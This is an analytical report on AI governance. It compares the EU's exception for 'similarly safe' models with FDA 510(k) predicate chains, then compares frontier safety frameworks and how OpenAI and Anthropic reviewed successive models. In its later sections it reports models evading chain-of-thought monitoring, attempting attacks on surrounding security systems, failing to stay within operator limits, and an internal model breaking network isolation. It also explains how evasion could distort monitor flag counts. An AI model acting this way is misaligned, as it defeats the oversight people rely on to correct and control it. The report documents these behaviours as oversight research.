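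The lack of public examples is little evidence of whether developers have used the exception, because using it would leave almost no public trace. A developer would send its justification to the AI Office and wouldn't have to publish a summary of the model's report. If all its models qualified, it wouldn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The shorter review could become the usual one, as it did for medical devices, unless the Commission raises the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. That threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Most of those models would be behind the frontier,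 and many would resemble an older model from the same company.

### Device clearance in the United States

In 1976 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) general authority to review medical devices before sale. Most devices already on the market could stay there. A manufacturer could also sell a new device through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law, by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, called the predicate. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes substantial equivalence as meaning that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

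Devices with the greatest potential for harm generally need premarket approval instead, which usually requires clinical trials. A lower-risk device with no predicate can go through the De Novo route. Once the FDA has cleared a device through 510(k), other manufacturers can cite it as a predicate, so a chain of predicates can grow without limit.

*Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* reports that the FDA cleared 701 artificial hip devices through the shorter 510(k) route between 1976 and 1995, and approved only 34 on the basis of clinical data. Clearances rose from 42 in the first five years to 404 in the last five. The manufacturers of the 701 devices did not have to provide clinical data on safety or effectiveness.

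Chains of predicates can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons use them to support weak tissue, for example in hernia repair. Each mesh typically cited only one predicate directly. When the researchers also traced the predicates' own predicates, the median mesh had 33 ancestors over an average of seven generations, and one had 165. These are underestimates, because the researchers could find no information about a device's predicates in 128 cases.

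If each generation were allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, as in the earlier example of drift, seven generations would nearly double the permitted risk. Nobody knows whether the meshes' risk grew at that rate, or at all. A long chain shows only that there were many opportunities for drift, so the studies of particular failures matter more than chain length.

### A hip implant and a mesh

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the regulatory ancestry of a failed device, DePuy's ASR hip implant. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. British registry data suggested that roughly one recipient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the American version, the ASR XL, without a clinical trial.

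The three researchers traced the implant's equivalence claims back through more than five decades and 95 devices. Some of the early devices were metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. Each claim covered only one step in the chain, so no reviewer had to ask whether the latest device still resembled the earliest ones, or whether those had worked. The case shows that the equivalence route could clear a seriously defective implant without any reviewer breaking the rules. A single case can't show how often this happens, especially since the researchers chose this one because the implant failed.

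Surgeons implanted transvaginal mesh in women whose pelvic organs had dropped out of position, and many patients later reported pain and injury. *Trials of Transvaginal Mesh Devices for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017), a search of FDA databases and published trials, reports that 61 of these devices had equivalence claims going back to two products, which the FDA had cleared in 1985 and 1996. No manufacturer had provided clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Where researchers ran randomised trials, they published them a median of five years after clearance.

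The manufacturer withdrew one of those two original products, a sling called ProteGen, in 1999 because of complications. Products whose clearance traced back to ProteGen stayed on the market. In 2016 the FDA moved meshes for this use into its highest risk class, which requires premarket approval. In 2019, after surgeons had been using such products for many years, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them.

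### Recalled predicates

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, asked whether problems pass from predicates to the later devices that cite them. They studied 156 devices that went through 510(k) and then had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for devices that could cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could find, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were about 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one later.

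For devices in general, the share with a recalled predicate is much lower. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate of about 4.3%, though the two studies may not have counted the same kinds of recall. Even with matched controls, the higher recall rate among descendants doesn't prove that their predicates caused it. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are more dangerous when they fail, and a predicate and its descendant are usually of the same kind. Still, a predicate's recall is obvious evidence for a reviewer to use and easy to get, and American law let manufacturers go on citing most recalled devices. It excluded a predicate only if the FDA had removed it from the market or a court had found that it broke the law, and most recalls are voluntary.

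### When the product changes its job

Equivalence also depends on how broadly a reviewer describes what a product is for. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that the FDA never clearly defined "intended use" and "indications for use", and that its reviewers applied the terms inconsistently. Over time, the FDA cleared heavily modified and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones, which researchers call "predicate creep".

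In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) mapped the predicates of devices with AI components that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a direct predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so a program's predicate might have analysed images for a different purpose. The researchers considered this a safety concern, because good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another. They found few recalls that might have involved the AI components, but most of these devices had been in use for only a short time.

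### The case for 510(k)

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute concluded that the route couldn't reliably establish that a device was safe and effective. A finding of equivalence means only that the new device is as good as the old one, and the FDA had never systematically assessed the devices on the market in 1976. The Institute recommended replacing 510(k) for moderate-risk devices with a system that judged safety and effectiveness directly. It did not claim that the devices in use were generally unsafe.

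The FDA refused to abolish the 510(k) route, and there were good arguments for keeping it. Most new devices are small improvements on familiar ones. A clinical trial for every new catheter or thermometer would be expensive, and doctors would learn very little from it. Reviewers can still ask for clinical data when laboratory tests leave doubt. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99% of 510(k) submissions had not led to one.

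That figure is reassuring for most devices, but less so for implants, where one bad product can harm tens of thousands of people before anyone notices. If the FDA clears 3,000 devices a year and only 0.5% have a serious recall, that is still 15 devices a year. Recalls also cover only known faults, and the mesh trials came years after the products. Equivalence therefore seems to work well where the predicate has a long, well-documented record and the consequences of error are small. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports a similar disagreement among critics over whether the whole route is unsound or only its use for risky or complex devices.

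### The FDA's changes

The FDA has closed some of the gaps. In 2014 it told manufacturers they could no longer cite one device for the intended use and another for the technology, a practice known as using "split predicates". In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, six years after the ASR recall. In 2018 it reported that nearly 20% of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and proposed to encourage the use of newer ones.

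A newer predicate is useful if it uses better technology, but it doesn't shorten the chain. The FDA made a more fundamental change in 2019, when it began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices show that the devices meet fixed performance criteria set by the agency, instead of testing them directly against a predicate. The manufacturer still has to name a predicate.

In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers choose predicates that perform as expected, have no unresolved safety problems and have not been recalled because of their design. A manufacturer that ignored these recommendations could still receive clearance.

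### Would the European rule drift in the same way?

The European exception is narrower than 510(k) in several respects, most importantly in its limit on capability. A device can use different technology from its predicate and still receive 510(k) clearance if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the evidence supports equivalence. To qualify for the European exception, an AI model must score no higher than its reference on every relevant benchmark. A new flagship more capable than all the developer's earlier models will therefore need the full assessment, whereas a new hip implant of an unusual design did not need one under 510(k).

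The European rule also requires a developer to stop relying on a reference model once there are reasonable grounds to doubt it, and then to re-examine the models that depended on it. If the FDA had followed this rule, the withdrawal of ProteGen in 1999 would have given manufacturers of the meshes that relied on it six months to find a sound predicate or provide their own evidence.

A developer can't easily rely on a rival's model either, because it must know the model well enough to judge it, which usually requires the weights. American manufacturers regularly cite competitors' devices with much less information. The AI Office has also discouraged comparison with careless competitors. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at a July 2026 meeting, the office told signatories to use "marginal-risk" clauses, which respond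 to rivals' unsafe models, only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The EU did repeat one American mistake by letting any model on the market before 10 July 2025 serve as a reference without a full assessment, just as the US let any device on the market in 1976 serve as a predicate. The effect should be smaller, because models become outdated much faster than hip implants and the new model can't be more capable than the old one. The chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of that time, and flagship models are now much more capable. But for years a developer could release a new, cheaper model at the level of o3 without outside testing, and criminals might find new uses for those abilities in the meantime.

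The European arrangement is weaker than the American one in two other ways. An FDA reviewer must agree that a device is equivalent before anyone can sell it. Under the Code, the developer decides whether its own model is similar enough and sends the AI Office its justification by release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report. The FDA also publishes its clearance decisions and many of the summaries behind them. Researchers needed those records to trace 95 ancestors of a hip implant and 61 descendants of two meshes. The AI Office could do a similar study with the reports it receives, but outside researchers could not.

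The comparison with devices has limits too. The long device chains took decades to form, and by then hospitals and registries had counted the failures. A company that releases a new model every four months would produce seven generations in just over two years, and most models would be obsolete before anyone had much experience with them. A model may even be obsolete before its six-month deadline.

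Safety records are also weaker evidence for AI models than for implants. When an implant is defective, patients keep returning to hospital, and a registry can detect the problem within a few years. The gravest risks from AI models are rare events that could harm many people at once. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 99.9% chance of avoiding one that year, and a model a hundred times safer has a 99.999% chance. Years without a catastrophe would hardly help reviewers tell the two apart, so a reference model can seem safe for its whole commercial life even if its risk was too high from the start.

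## Have AI developers written the same rules for reviewing their models?

Developers who sign the European Code still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they record these decisions in published safety frameworks. The frameworks have similar outlines, but they cover different risks and commit developers to different responses when safeguards fall short.

### Five policies in late 2026

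The table compares the policies of five leading developers. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the policies that METR quoted in December 2025, and any of them may have revised its policy since.

OpenAI was rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said this was because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first drawn up in 2023. But on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version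 among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 version seems to have remained in force.

| Developer and policy | Risks covered | Thresholds and baseline | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; AI systems that might sabotage important work; automated research | Significant help to people with basic technical training; for novel weapons, the baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023 | No unconditional promise to pause; Anthropic keeps to a stricter standard if it is confident that rivals do too |
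| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" levels; for biology at "High", the baseline is the tools of 2021 | No release at "High", and safeguards during development at "Critical"; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (AI that pursues unintended goals) | "Critical Capability Levels"; for weapons, the baseline is a world without generative AI | Conditions for halting both deployment and development |
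| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | How far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Results on quantitative benchmarks | Conditions for halting deployment but not development |

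The lists of risks overlap mostly on weapons and cyberattacks. Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, eleven cover biological weapons, but only six cover automated AI research and two cover persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework but removed it in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. The European Code partly counteracts this change by requiring everyone who signs its safety chapter to assess harmful manipulation.

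The policies also differ on who decides. OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from an internal advisory group. Anthropic's policies up to version 2.2 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, found that most other developers leave it unclear who can make or veto the final decision. Even a clear rule needs staff to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

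### How much the frameworks have in common

In August 2024, every policy that METR studied used capability thresholds. By December 2025, only nine of twelve did, because Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had since written policies without them. Only seven policies included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so two developers with the same thresholds could reach different conclusions because one tested more thoroughly.

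METR checked whether each element was present, while the SaferAI researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect how demanding the criteria are, since those other industries have had decades to write their rules and AI developers have had only a few years.

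The researchers also combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. If every framework contained the same commitments, this figure would equal every developer's own score. By contrast, if there were only two criteria and two developers each fully met a different one, each would score 50% but the combined score would be 100%. Even Anthropic was 20 points below the combined score, so its competitors had already made stronger commitments on some criteria.

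| Part of the framework | Best scores combined | Median developer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The frameworks differ least in risk analysis, where a developer should state how much risk it will accept, mainly because they are all weak there. Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. They differ more in governance, where a few developers have made firm commitments and most have made almost none. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

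These scores measure whether a framework includes a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework. They also come from a single date, so they can't show whether the frameworks are becoming more alike. Anthropic replaced its framework, which had scored highest, two months after the study appeared.

### Similar words and different limits

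OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic word their thresholds for known biological weapons differently, but all three seem to have roughly the same kind of person in mind. OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's threshold concerns a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a scientific or technical education. Anthropic refers to people with undergraduate science degrees.

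The developers' policies don't define how much help is too much. OpenAI looks for "meaningful" assistance, Microsoft for "meaningful uplift" and Anthropic for an ability to "significantly help". Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure without a model and 10% complete it with one. Under the same policy, one reviewer could call this significant because the success rate doubled, and another could call it insignificant because 90% still failed.

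The thresholds differ more for skilled attackers. A model might help an expert, well-funded team produce a known and very dangerous agent in quantity but do little for novices. Meta lists this among its threat scenarios, so the model could reach Meta's critical level if the team couldn't succeed without it. Meta would then have to stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk. The model would fall short of OpenAI's "High" level, which concerns novices, so OpenAI's policy would not require the safeguards that come with that level. It would probably also fall short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which mostly concerns novel threats. Microsoft would probably rate it "Medium".

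Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model reaches it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training usually grows ninefold a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

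But if each developer applied this rule to its own progress, the limits would differ. A company that usually grows fourfold a year would reach the threshold at 16-fold growth, and one that usually grows ninefold would reach it at 81-fold. An outsider would also need the company's internal records to check either figure. The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions to the company's thresholds for automated research and novel weapons.

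Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, without specifying the tests in advance. It acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good assessment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of these policies also depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

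Anthropic's policy began in 2023 with a firmer promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels".

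Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

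The current policy therefore has two sets of safeguards, those Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do and stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require safeguards that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to defeat reliably, and protection of a model's weights to roughly RAND's security level 4, a standard designed with well-resourced state attackers in mind. Anthropic commits to following the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

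Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change is smaller than it looks. Earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones, so the company had never fully bound itself. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed a model for six weeks.

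Critics object that being free to pause does not replace a promise to do so. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment among the actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, such as very strict filtering of biology questions.

Karnofsky is right that a company can always rewrite a voluntary policy. But under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to pause, break its promise or change the text in public, and outsiders could have seen which it did. Under the new wording, it can continue without doing any of these if it explains its reasoning. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and aims to submit them to outside reviewers, which gives readers more information about its decisions but fewer grounds for saying that one breaches the policy.

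OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness even without the clause about rivals. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered version 2 better organised than its predecessor but "underspecified", because it gives little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A company that hasn't set a required level of confidence can lower its standard without invoking an exception.

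### Do these clauses lower the common standard?

Rivals' conduct can change the requirements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in opposite directions. OpenAI starts from its full requirements and may relax them if one rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from its own plan and accepts the stricter standard once it is confident about the others.

Either way, the number of rivals matters. If four rivals each have a 90% chance of keeping to a strict standard in a given year, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four do so is about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, OpenAI would have grounds to consider relaxing its requirements, and Anthropic's condition for following its stricter recommendations would not be met. With ten rivals, the chance that all keep to the standard falls to 35%.

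OpenAI's clause could bring companies' standards closer together while lowering the overall level of protection. Suppose OpenAI would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and a rival would accept 10 in 100,000. OpenAI could loosen its limit to 9 in 100,000 and still be more protective than the rival, as the clause requires. The ratio between the two limits would shrink from 10 to 1.1, but their geometric mean would roughly triple, from about 3.2 to 9.5 in 100,000. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but it would make that judgement itself.

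Anthropic's condition could keep a low standard in place. If two companies both adopted it, each would wait for evidence that the other had tightened its safeguards. They could settle on either the strict standard or the loose one, and neither would have a reason to change its standard alone. They would need a way to check on each other. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

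So far, there is more evidence that developers have weakened their written commitments than that they have acted less carefully. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of its clause, and in September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's removal of the pledge is the clearest example of a developer weakening a written commitment because of its rivals, and Anthropic did this in anticipation of how they would behave. The SaferAI researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively, and they found that several frameworks had already become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

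### The law and the vague promise

California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers another reason to promise less, because they can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The law makes existing promises more reliable but makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. It is still unclear what counts as a violation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separated their legal obligations from their broader policies. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Calvin criticised Anthropic's version as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

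A practical reason to keep the documents separate is that the legal definitions of catastrophic risk don't match the companies' own. As a result, the document a regulator can most easily enforce may leave out the company's strongest commitments. If other developers also separate them, their legal documents may become similar because each contains little beyond the legal minimum.

### Looking for a common measure

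Anthropic and OpenAI both now favour shared rules. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. OpenAI proposes common capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better.

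Outsiders could compare models' perplexity across companies if everyone used the same test text. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens, for example because one developer had removed that material from the training data. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Anthropic's thresholds mostly describe particular dangerous abilities. A common standard would have to combine the two approaches or choose between them.

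Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Meta and xAI are not among the founders, so unless they join or adopt comparable safeguards, a release by either could still give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements.

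## Does each developer hold its successive models to one standard?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough for outsiders to follow many of their decisions about how to apply their policies to particular models from mid-2025 to late 2026. Both companies added safeguards as their models became more capable. OpenAI also replaced many of its tests, and Anthropic replaced tests and redefined its highest thresholds. Neither company publishes a numerical estimate of residual risk for each model, so outsiders can see that the safeguards improved, but not whether they improved enough to keep the risk constant.

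### OpenAI from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.1 Astra

| Model | OpenAI's classification | Main grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "High" in biology, as a precaution | No definitive evidence that the model could help novices, but too much doubt to assume otherwise | Release with stronger biology safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Similar doubt about its hacking ability | Release with stronger cyber safeguards |
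| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Critical" in cybersecurity; "High" in biology, as a precaution | Working attacks on well-defended software; much better results than GPT-5.6 Sol | Release with advanced cyber features restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Not published | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI shelved the release |

OpenAI has been consistent in how it treats doubt about dangerous abilities. It applied the stricter classification to both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex before it had proof that this was warranted. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

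A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, without suggesting any ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

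An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used as its main comparison. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Results from one browser and one operating system are limited evidence about "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously.

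### Astra compared with its predecessor

OpenAI decided to release Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company gives no number for "sufficiently", but its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough check. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8.

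Astra solved about 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol. If danger grows in proportion to that score, the risk that gets past refusals fell by about half. But Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and Sol on only one, in OpenAI's own test of breaking through the kinds of software it uses to confine models. If danger grew tenfold, in line with that result, that risk roughly doubled.

Neither calculation accounts for attackers who keep trying or for the other safeguards, including restricted access. Both may also make Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI says it designed some of its standard attack prompts to defeat earlier models. The published results are compatible with either a stricter or a looser standard for Astra.

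Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, and OpenAI considers monitoring important. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway because it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules and had stronger protections overall.

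OpenAI set one risk against others, as the European GAMAB rule allows. However, the two changes in Astra, that it is harder to monitor and appears to misbehave less, aren't independent. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitors relied on the models' written reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. Suppose, for example, that both models misbehaved ten times. A monitor that caught eight of Sol's cases and four of Astra's would report half as many flags for Astra, although the two behaved equally badly. OpenAI did have other evidence that Astra behaved better. In one test that tempted the models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

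On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting.

### When the tests wear out

OpenAI retired the two cyber tests it had used for the "High" threshold because recent models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. This does little harm while OpenAI treats every new flagship as at least "High", since only the test for the next level then matters.

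The biology results depend heavily on how the tests are scored. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and bases each test's threshold on the performance of human experts. Models often refuse biology questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Threshold for "High" | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
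|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds on its ordinary scores and three if refusals count as correct. The adjustment matters for comparisons over time because, without it, a developer could make a model look less knowledgeable by training it to refuse more often. OpenAI concluded that Astra should remain "High" as a precaution, the same classification it gave ChatGPT agent fourteen months earlier. It said laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

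OpenAI is replacing two of its three tests for the "Critical" level in biology with three based on unpublished laboratory data, although Astra scored far below the threshold on both old tests. In one old test, software files contained a hint about the number of correct answers, and some unfinished versions of the model used it. In the other, a computer program judged the answers, and nobody had checked them against real biology. The change seems to be an improvement, but OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary, says they were difficult to set, and expects to change them.

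Astra stayed below all four current thresholds. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.40 and Sol scored 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. Two more improvements of that size would reach the threshold. If OpenAI raises it before then, readers will need to know whether the company did so because it learned something about the test or because the old limit was inconvenient.

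Other changes make it hard to compare models that are several generations apart. OpenAI changed the scoring of one cyber benchmark between Sol and Astra, which slightly raised the results. It also warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from older system cards with the latest ones. A reader can compare Astra with Sol, and Sol with the model before it, but can't reliably combine those comparisons to measure the change over several generations. OpenAI could solve this by running an early model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, on every new set of tests and publishing the results.

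### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its operators' limits in internal tests.

The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model for its behaviour, even after spending heavily on development and announcing no new dangerous capability. It doesn't show whether the company applied the same standard to the original Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse on the same tests, or OpenAI may have raised its standard, which the timing makes plausible. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most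 capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had broken through network isolation. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it now trained frontier models in isolation from the internet and assessed safety risks at several stages of development.

To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need both models' results on the same behavioural tests and the score at which OpenAI refuses to release a model.

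### Anthropic from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against theft of the model's weights and misuse for weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed these protections, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that it did. Since then, it has released some of its leading models to everyone and offered others only to selected partners.

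| Model | Models Anthropic compared it with | Anthropic's judgement | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Earlier Claude models | Could not rule out serious help with known weapons | General release with ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 | A "striking leap" on many benchmarks | Selected partners |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Anthropic's most capable model | "does not advance the capability frontier" | General release with ASL-3 |
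| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Fable 5: general release with high-risk tasks blocked; Mythos 5: a few partners |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" for novel weapons | General release with ASL-3; cyber safeguards close to Fable 5's |

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a few trusted partners get Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant blocks. Anthropic judged the same abilities acceptable for general use with the blocks and for a small group without them, which shows why a standard can't consist of a limit on capability alone.

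Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and updated Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

### Judging a model by a stronger one

Anthropic reviews a model less intensively if it has already assessed a more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company may omit costly work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 uses similar reasoning. This is Anthropic's own version of the European exception for "similarly safe or safer" models.

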